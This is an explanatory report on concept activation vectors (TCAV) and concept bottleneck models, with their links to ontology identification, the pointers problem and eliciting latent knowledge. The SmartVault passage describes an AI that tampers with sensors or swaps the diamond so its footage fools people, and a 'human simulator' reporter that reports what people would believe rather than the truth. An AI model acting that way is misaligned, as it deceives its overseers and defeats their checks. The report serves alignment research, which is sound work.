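# Concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models as partial translations between AI representations and human concepts

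## What would it mean to match an AI's internal variables to human concepts?

Concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models are two methods for relating the numbers inside a neural network to concepts that people have words for, such as "striped" or "swollen". A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that researchers look for inside a trained network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network built so that its predictions must pass through named concepts. Both methods were developed mainly for image classifiers, to explain why a network gave a particular answer. They also bear on the older AI alignment problem of finding the things people care about inside a machine's model of the world.

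A neural network computes in stages called layers. A photograph enters as a long list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds them up and applies a simple fixed function to produce a new list of numbers. The next layer does the same with that list, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for "zebra". The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, and nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between.

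Anyone with access to a network can read its activations, but it is hard to say which facts about the world they represent. The idea of a latent variable helps here. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. If a weather station reports temperature, rainfall and wind but has no instrument for sunshine, then sunshine is latent for whoever reads the report, although the other readings give clues about it. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it in September 1846. Two agents can also share all their data and still differ in what they can infer from it. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser measurements,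 but only the drone can work out the shapes of nearby objects from them.

An ontology is the set of basic variables or concepts that a person or an AI uses to represent the world. Ontology identification means finding which parts of an AI's internal model correspond to which human concepts.

### The diamond maximizer

The problem first came up as one about goals. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, starts with the seemingly precise goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes most other difficulties but leaves two. The programmers may not know what the universe ultimately consists of, and so may not know what a carbon atom is. Or they may know exactly what a diamond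 is but be unable to find one in the agent's model because they cannot read the model's format.

Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to maximize the amount of diamond. The agent represents each carbon atom by the integer 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to, and its goal counts the 6s whose list holds exactly four 6s. Experiments then turn up evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. A person would decide that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would keep the same goal. But the agent can only consider universes made of classical atoms, so its simplest explanation of the new data is a gigantic classical computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in that imaginary outer universe, and it is not obvious what this would lead it to do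 in the real one.

The article calls the commonsense move utility rebinding but gives no formula for it. Even a good formula would leave some cases unresolved, such as carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond depends on why people wanted diamonds, which physics can't determine. An AI is also likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revises the laws of nature, and that would break a goal written for the old representation too. This is normal for neural networks, because training keeps changing their representations.

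De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed a rule for carrying values from an old ontology to a new one in very small worlds. Let U give the value of each state in the old ontology, O₀, and let φ be a function from the new ontology, O₁, to O₀. Then U(φ(s)) gives a value to every state s in O₁. De Blanc chose φ and a map in the other direction so that translating a state into the other ontology, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back would come close to the direct prediction. In the worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs of a simple search sent the ends to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner ones, so the agent still wants the right-hand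 end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

### The pointers problem

The diamond maximizer has to translate its own goal from one model of the world to another. When an AI works for people, the goal is theirs, but the AI may have the better model. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains why this is difficult even for an idealized human who reasons perfectly from evidence. Nearly everything people value is a latent variable in their own model of the world. Their eyes receive photons, from which they infer the trees, cars and other people they care about. They also care about the true values of those variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy does not merely want to believe that the friend is happy.

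An AI that learns from people's judgements has access only to their estimates. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if its news broadcasts show mass graves, but not if its massacres go unreported, because then they notice nothing wrong in the pictures. The AI concludes that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

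The thing a person values, as opposed to their estimate of it, may not exist, so an AI cannot always aim at it directly. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts, though nothing in the world corresponds to that. The concept "tree" is easier to match because it names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. We can learn about other trees by examining one, so even a very alien mind would have reason to use the concept. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the human model will sometimes predict badly, but if it keeps its own model, the variables that human values depend on may not be defined in it.

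### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), recasts the difficulty as a machine learning task. In its scenario, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators, and an AI operates the actuators. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

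Some action sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage looks fine too. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. So the designers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They train it on easy cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

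At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers from what the predictor itself represents. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z) in space, the direct translator checks which points hold the diamond and whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. Wherever the human labellers are right, the two reporters give identical answers and so get identical scores in training. Their answers differ when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when the reporter is needed.

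Christiano and colleagues point out that de Blanc's map has the same problem. If the world is in state X but tampered sensors show people state Y, the map that best preserves the human model's predictions sends X to Y. It should instead send X to "a state where the sensors show Y".

### Kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" in two senses. When comparing their work with earlier writing, they mean the general task of mapping between an AI's model and a human's so that goals stated in human terms become usable, and they call the pointers problem essentially equivalent. In their main argument, they use the term only for the case where the trained network does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the remaining task is to find the correspondence. This narrower sense excludes networks that themselves run learning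 or planning procedures. Here they also consider only unambiguous questions, such as whether someone took the diamond, and leave out puzzles like carbon-14. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short notice accompanying the work, presents the mapping between the two models as the core difficulty. In the longer text, Christiano and colleagues are less sure, and guess that ontology identification makes up anywhere from 5% to 50% of what remains to be solved.

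"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes three kinds of mismatch between an AI's internal variables and human concepts. An AI may work at a lower level than people do, representing atoms where people think of solid objects and fluids. It may work at a higher level, predicting events from principles about memes and societies without any variable for what an individual person believes. Or the mismatch may be messy, with internal structure that nobody would recognize as an abstraction. The paper presents messy mismatches as the greatest concern. It describes an AI with radically different physics as a useful mental picture but an unlikely outcome, and gives large language models as an example of systems in which researchers recognize some of the structure but much of it remains opaque.

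Whether a translation exists at all is a fair question, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do or why anyone should expect them to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, supply part of an answer. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observables X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. In each agent's model, the latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. One agent can then guarantee that its latent variable Λ is a function of the other's, whatever the other's happens to be, exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

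- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both conditions. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides no information about the state of a distant one. Redundancy is necessary because the other agent might use X₁ itself as its latent variable, in which case Λ has to be readable from X₁ alone.

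Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to think that concepts converge a good deal in practice. Small children learn words from a handful of examples, and separately trained networks end up with similar representations. This is encouraging for concepts like trees and temperatures, but it helps less in the SmartVault. When the camera can't detect tampering, the footage no longer determines whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. The theorem tolerates small errors, but it measures them on average, so rare tampering adds very little to the measured error.

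### A function from machine space to human space

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CAVs, defines an interpretation as a function g: E_m → E_h. The paper treats a network's state as a point in E_m, a vector space whose basis vectors correspond to data such as input features and activations. People work in E_h, whose basis vectors correspond to an unknown set of human concepts. Like de Blanc's φ, g maps the unfamiliar ontology to the familiar one.

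Kim and colleagues say that g, the map from the model's vector space E_m to the space of human concepts E_h, "need not be perfect". It may fail to explain parts of E_m, and it cannot cover every human concept in E_h. A CAV defines g for one concept at a time. Given example inputs with and without the concept, a linear classifier finds the direction in activation space that separates them. A g built this way can leave out a lot. If a layer has 1,000 numbers and g scores 50 concepts by how far the activation lies along each CAV, the activation can still change along at least 950 independent directions without changing any of the scores.

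A linear g also limits which translations are possible. If the predictor had one number per point in space, equal to 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, then "the diamond is in the vault" would be the sum of the numbers for points inside the vault, and a CAV could capture it. Christiano and colleagues mention another predictor, in which the diamond is present when two variables are equal. If those variables take the values 0 and 1, no single direction separates "equal" from "unequal", so a CAV that reads only those two variables would miss the concept even though they encode it.

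De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models. Concept methods instead use labelled examples, because they need a way to choose among possible translations. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) observes that the data and the model may allow several sound translations, including one in which a concept has the opposite of its intended meaning. It distinguishes methods that fix the choice before training from those that search for an aligned translation afterwards. CBMs belong to the first group. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes them as mapping pixels to concepts such as "red" or "dog", usually with human labels for those concepts, and then mapping the concepts to the answer. Linear classifiers on the activations of a trained network, including CAVs, belong to the second.

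Both methods are candidates for a partial translation because they work on a network's internal variables and do not rely on its answers alone. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour cannot by itself guarantee an honest agent. Both methods also proceed concept by concept, so failing to match one concept does not invalidate the other matches. But a linear classifier for "diamond in the room" is itself a small reporter. Christiano and colleagues warn that someone who searches a network for a diamond neuron could find a "human thinks there is a diamond" neuron. If the people labelling the examples are never wrong, their labels fit both neurons equally well.

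### Five tests

The literature has no agreed standard for judging how good a partial translation is. This report uses the five questions below to compare the methods in later sections. None of the works discussed proposed these questions as a set.

1. Readout: can people read the concept out of the activations accurately? Kim and colleagues checked their classifiers on examples held back from training, a third as many as they had trained on. Classifiers for colours did well at every layer of the network, while those for objects improved in the later layers. Poor accuracy does not prove that a concept is absent, since a linear classifier may simply be too weak to find it.

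2. Use: does the model rely on the concept? Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, sometimes the wrong one. They then removed the captions from the test pictures. The networks went on recognizing cabs, so they had relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, some networks had leaned on the caption.

3. Purity: does the variable carry that concept and nothing else? Kim and colleagues made a CAV for "CEO" from photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes. The vector had picked up business suits along with the job.

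4. Coverage: how much of the model's computation do the named concepts account for? A network that grades diabetic eye disease may respond to the small aneurysms and laser scars that doctors look for. That leaves open whether it also responds to something in the retina for which doctors have no name. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for such gaps by comparing concepts that people have labelled with structure that unsupervised methods extract from a model's representations.

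5. Reach: does the match hold on inputs that nobody could label? Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them right. "The code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct" fit those labels equally well. They come apart on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. A CAV for "correct code" made from the same labels inherits the same ambiguity.

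*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) has a shorter list, which requires that concepts capture key features of the input, support good performance on the task, and correspond to constructs that people understand. It assumes the last requirement is always met when people supply the concept labels. The purity and reach tests allow for the possibility that human labels don't guarantee this. For example, Kim and colleagues chose the CEO photographs themselves, but the resulting concept vector also matched pinstripes.

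## How does a concept activation vector find a concept in a trained network?

Kim and colleagues designed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for networks that are already trained. It does not change the weights, and the concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras, an analyst needs pictures of striped things, other pictures and access to the network's activations. TCAV finds a direction in the activations for "striped" and then tests whether moving along it raises the score for "zebra".

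### Finding the direction

The analyst collects a set of examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images for contrast. The sets can be small. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records each picture's activation at one chosen layer. In an image network, a layer usually holds a grid of w × h positions with c numbers at each, so the activation is a list of m = w × h × c numbers. Each picture is then a point in m-dimensional space.

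The analyst then trains a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The probe multiplies each of the m numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "striped" if the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary. The list of weights is a vector in the same space, perpendicular to the boundary and pointing towards the striped side. The CAV is this vector scaled to length 1.

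The same method works outside vision. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (2025) applies it to Aurora, an AI weather model, with one probe each for land versus sea, extreme heat and atmospheric instability. There are other ways to get a direction. The simplest one in *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) is to subtract the mean activation of the random pictures from the mean activation of the concept pictures, which needs no classifier. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a second AI model rates every picture for every concept, so nobody has to pick example sets by hand. A linear regression from activations to ratings then gives the direction.

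A probe that sorts new pictures well shows that the concept can be read from the layer's activations, but later layers may still ignore it. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, draws this distinction for medical findings and argues that a finding is useful for monitoring the model only if the model uses it to form an answer. The second half of TCAV is meant to test whether the network uses the concept.

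### Measuring the effect on the answer

The layers after the chosen one turn an activation into a raw score h for the class, here "zebra". For a picture x with activation f(x) and a CAV v, Kim and colleagues define the sensitivity to the concept as a directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The fraction compares the zebra score before and after a step of size ε along the CAV. The expression on the right gives the same number and is easier to compute. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises as each of the m numbers rises. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of v and adds up the results. If S(x) is positive, making the activation slightly more "striped" would raise this picture's zebra score.

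The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | S | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes |
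| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1 | Yes |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.75. The second picture's 0.2 counts as much as the first picture's 2.0, although the concept has ten times the effect on the first. Kim and colleagues note that another measure could account for size, but they count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class. A score of 1 can therefore mean a strong effect on every picture or a barely detectable one.

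The derivative is also a local measure. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains TCAV as replacing the later layers with a linear approximation around each picture's activation, while leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The approximation is good for small changes but may be poor for large ones, such as painting out a zebra's stripes.

### Separating concepts from noise

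Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time, and compute a TCAV score for each run. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the score expected from a direction with no consistent effect. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, in this case two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

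In the zebra experiment, some CAVs for "dotted" had high scores for zebras at one layer, but the test rejected them. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the usual reading of the scores. A score near 1 means the concept pushes pictures towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. A concept can pass the test without being important. With 500 runs, for example, a mean score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would be more than three standard errors from 0.5 and would pass easily.

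Counting signs also makes the score unstable for weak concepts. Schnoor and colleagues show that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of examples, N, grows. But if a concept has no influence on a picture's score, the true derivative is zero, so the small error left in the CAV determines the sign. Adding examples shrinks this error but doesn't make the sign more predictable.

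Their remedy, α-TCAV, replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A derivative near zero counts as about a half. A very large α brings back the original score. If α is instead 1 divided by the standard error of S, then under their statistical model Φ(αS) is the probability that the true derivative is positive. With a standard error of 0.5 for every picture, the four zebras above would count as about 1.00, 0.66, 0.34 and 0.99, where the original method has 1, 1, 0 and 1. The new score, their average, is still close to 0.75 because the middle two values still add up to 1, but analysts can now see which pictures provide the evidence. Schnoor and colleagues also advise analysts to use all their examples for a single CAV, since splitting the examples among many CAVs makes each CAV noisier.

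Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair are hard to compare because their CAVs point in similar directions, since both sets of pictures show hair. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe on one concept against the other and call the result a relative CAV. For "striped", they train it against pictures of dotted and meshed textures combined. A high score then means that stripes count towards the class more than those alternatives do, so the score depends on which alternatives the analyst chose. Many of their experiments, including the one on zebras, used relative CAVs.

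### Experiments on image classifiers

Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. None of these concepts was among the networks' classes. Some results were unsurprising, such as that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Other results suggested biases in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and racial concepts were relevant to "ping-pong ball". Mucsányi and colleagues interpret the published scores as showing an effect of the East Asian and African concepts. The signal for race grew stronger towards the final layer, whereas textures such as stripes influenced the zebra score in earlier layers. Nobody had trained the networks to recognize race or gender, so an audit limited to their official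 classes would not have tested for either.

The dumbbell experiment used the sets of 30 pictures. Earlier researchers had generated a few images that strongly activated a network's "dumbbell" output and noticed that they showed an arm holding the dumbbell. The experiment used TCAV to measure this association, and "arms" scored higher for dumbbells than the other concepts did.

To check the CAVs directly, Kim and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted its pixels to push the activation as far as possible along a CAV. The CAVs for knitted fabric, corgis and huskies produced patterns that resembled those things. Kim and colleagues also ranked photographs of neckties by similarity to a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing neckties. The CAV had captured something about women, but this does not show that it had captured modelling.

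Mucsányi and colleagues warn that accepting these results because they make sense is confirmation bias. People then judge an explanation by what they think the network should use, instead of finding out what it does use. A zebra classifier could in principle rely on grassland and still get a plausible score for stripes. To check the results, researchers need cases where they know by other means what the network uses.

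Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a different rate of wrong captions. At a rate of 0.3, for instance, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead of its correct caption. The networks' accuracy on pictures without captions then gave an approximate ground truth. For the caption CAVs, the researchers kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels.

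The TCAV scores closely followed the ground truth. For cabs, the score for the image concept was high in every network. For cucumbers, that score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did accuracy without captions. This is much better evidence than the zebra result, but the test was easy because the two concepts occupied separate parts of the picture and the researchers knew in advance which two to compare.

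The researchers used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty people recruited online each saw maps from one network, covering three classes and two kinds of map. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were. Their ratings correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right. The comparison with TCAV is uneven, however, because the researchers compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves and did not ask the participants to interpret them.

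### A disagreement with a doctor

The medical experiment used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The scale runs from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with this grade and low for an irrelevant sign.

For grade 1, small aneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a second type of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases as grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the second type less weight at grade 1.

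The score pointed to a possible cause of a known error, in terms a doctor could act on. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the sign's influence would improve the grading, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

These experiments mainly address two of the five tests, readout and use. The probes' accuracy measures readout. The TCAV score is evidence about use, and the caption experiment is the best support for it. Sorting pictures gives an informal check of purity, which the CAVs for "CEO" and "model women" did not clearly pass. The experiments provide little evidence about coverage, because the score evaluates only the concepts that an analyst thought to test. They don't address reach, because people could recognize the concept in every example they chose.

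### Recent uses in medicine and genomics

Medicine has remained a common application. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, studied software that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They tested nine concepts that cardiologists already link to heart failure. Left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left side of the heart, had the highest score, at 0.984. This agrees with medical knowledge, but because all nine concepts should matter, the analysis was unlikely to expose a bad reason for a prediction. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

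Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 control classifiers, each to detect one of four features of skin lesions, on pairs of images that differed in that feature and were closely matched on six others. TCAV passed on a classifier if the feature that classifier was trained to detect had the highest average score, and differed significantly from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. It passed on 11 of the 16. It failed on all four classifiers built on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, and on one older-style network trained to detect pigmentation. A rival method, which used an image generator to vary one feature at a time and recorded the classifier's response, passed on all 16.

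Rahman and colleagues also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was 0.83 times the typical value for real melanoma classifiers, far above the limit of 0.25 they had set beforehand. The classifier's output hardly varied from picture to picture, but TCAV counts only signs, so its score doesn't reflect that. The rival method's value was well below the limit before the researchers corrected for the small variation in output, but rose to 0.47 afterward, so that method did not clearly pass this check either.

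TCAV can also miss a concept that matters. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that sorts images of the gut into normal and abnormal in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (2025). They trained 20 CAVs for "polyp" and 20 for "instrument", and balanced the example sets so that instruments were equally common in pictures with and without polyps. "Polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones in all 20 runs. "Instrument" had no statistically significant score, which seemed right because instruments appear in both kinds of image.

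The researchers then pasted instruments into images that had none. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, so instruments did make the network more likely to classify an image as normal. Storås and colleagues suggest that the probes may have estimated the direction badly. The results may also differ because pasting in a whole instrument moves the activation much further than the tiny change whose effect the derivative measures. Either way, a non-significant score is weak evidence that a concept doesn't affect a network's predictions. Three of the five gastroenterologists who reviewed the TCAV scores liked them, but Storås and colleagues concluded that none of the study's explanation methods was ready for clinical use.

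*TPCAV* (Yang and Mahony, 2026) applied concept vectors to networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each protein prefers a short DNA pattern called a motif, so the researchers made concept examples by inserting the motif into random stretches of the human genome. In most networks, the protein's own motif had a positive effect on the prediction, as it should, but TCAV showed a negative effect for two proteins, CTCF and NANOG.

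The cause was redundancy in the activations. In Yang and Mahony's example, five activations all respond to a motif, and the network multiplies them by +10, +8, +3, +1 and −5. If the motif raises each activation by one unit, the prediction goes up by 17. But any one of the five is enough to tell sequences with the motif from those without it. A probe that relies on the fifth alone will produce a CAV along which the derivative is −5, so the test of use gives the wrong sign even though the probe detects the concept perfectly well.

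They fix this by using principal component analysis to re-express the activations along uncorrelated axes before training the probe. This transformation is reversible, so the network's predictions don't change. With it, every protein's own motif had a positive effect. The improved method also showed that stretches rich in the bases G and C generally raised the prediction in networks given only the DNA sequence, but lowered it in two networks that also receive measurements of how accessible the DNA is. Yang and Mahony infer that the sequence-only networks had used these bases as a stand-in for accessibility. They could check the motifs' signs against known answers, but this finding was not obvious in advance and had no such check.

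## When does a concept vector pick up something other than the concept?

Analysts name a CAV after the pictures they used to make it, but they train the probe only to separate those pictures from others. Any signal that helps separate them can therefore end up in the vector.

### Separating direction and concept direction

In Yang and Mahony's DNA networks, TCAV gave some motifs the wrong sign because several activations carried the same signal. Noise can cause the same error. Suppose a layer has two units. The concept raises the first by 1 and doesn't affect the second, while an unrelated feature, such as brightness, raises both by the same amount.

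| Picture | Concept | Brightness | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Absent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | Present | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Present | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Unit 1 alone can't sort these pictures, because B has a higher value than C. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness and sorts them perfectly. A linear probe therefore learns the direction (1, −1)/√2.

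Now take a class whose score rises one for one with unit 2 and doesn't depend on unit 1. Adding the concept to a picture changes only unit 1, so it doesn't affect the class score. But the score's gradient is (0, 1), so the derivative along the CAV is −0.71 for every picture and the TCAV score is 0. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the concept counts heavily against the class.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals like brightness "distractors". They correct for them by predicting each activation from the concept label, whereas a probe predicts the label from the activations. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the difference of means described earlier. In the table, the mean activation is (2.5, 1.5) with the concept and (1.5, 1.5) without it. The difference is (1, 0), and the derivative along it is correctly 0.

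Pahde and colleagues checked this in real networks. They made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by printing a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and the change in activation gave them the true direction. The difference of means was closer to that direction than the probe's vector across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on three datasets, even though the probe was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV points in the true direction.

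Another test used synthetic birds in which a single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class and all other parts were random. A network that classifies these birds well has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In two of the three networks, CAVs computed as a difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from probes gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third network, every method did equally well. This distance ignores sign, so a score of 0 counts as a success just as a score of 1 does.

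A better direction also helped when Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to ignore the timestamp, but it helped some networks more than others. In one network, the share of the prediction that they could attribute to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the better direction, but only to between 54% and 60% with the probes. In another, the better direction reduced that share only from 30% to 28%. Accuracy in that network rose from 0.54 to 0.73 on pictures with timestamps but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean pictures. Pahde and colleagues still recommend probes when the aim is only to detect whether a concept is present.

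### Concepts that occur together

The difference of means averages out distractors only if they are unrelated to the concept label. If most of the people wearing neckties in a dataset are men, beards will also be more common in the pictures with neckties than in those without. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this problem in CAVs they computed as differences of means from photographs of celebrities. Concepts that often appeared together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar vectors. Pushing an image generator's activations along such a vector to add a necktie may also add a moustache.

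Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability* using Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images contain several simple shapes. They varied how often colours, shapes and textures occurred together, and trained a network on each of three versions. When all combinations were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When every red shape was a triangle, they were slightly similar. When red and triangle occurred only together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue, often had CAVs pointing in partly opposite directions, so moving towards "red" also meant moving away from "blue".

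This affected the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues call this misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles and so probably didn't use colour. That shows the network didn't need red, but red was a reliable sign of a triangle in this dataset, and a network could give it some weight without making mistakes. Recolouring the shapes and recording the change in the class score would have tested this more directly.

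Erogullari and colleagues try to separate entangled CAVs by training them together with a penalty:

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Here L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their own concepts, each row of C is a CAV of length 1, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty, weighted by α, is zero when all the CAVs are perpendicular. After 300 rounds of training, the CAVs were almost perpendicular and still sorted pictures nearly as well as before. The tests on image generation are more convincing, since good sorting doesn't guarantee a good direction. In those tests, the new vectors could add a necktie without the features that usually accompany it.

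Perpendicular vectors aren't always correct, though. A network may represent beards and moustaches along overlapping directions because both are facial hair. If two concepts always occur together in the examples, their labels are identical and no penalty can determine which vector belongs to which concept, so analysts need pictures that show one without the other. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this problem in both CAVs and ordinary probes, where a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

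### Layers that disagree

The analyst's choice of layer can reverse the result. In one Elements network, Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "cross" for the class "solid red squares". The TCAV score suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at a later one. The probes for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer, so inaccurate probes don't explain the reversal. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it.

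To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues took the share p of layers where a concept scored above the average for random vectors, and computed |2(p − 0.5)|. This is 1 if all layers give the same result and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for the photographs. But in 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, the value was 0.5 or less, which means at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest.

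There is a mathematical reason to expect some disagreement. Let f be the function that turns an activation a at an earlier layer into the activation at a later one. Two CAVs, v₁ and v₂, have the same effect on the network only if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this requires f to be a linear function plus one that repeats with period v₁, and a trained network is unlikely to have exactly that form. They also searched directly for the v₂ that best matched a given v₁, and some error always remained. The ordinary CAVs matched each other better than random vectors did, so the layers do share something. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that each layer represents different aspects of the concept, and advise analysts to test several layers.

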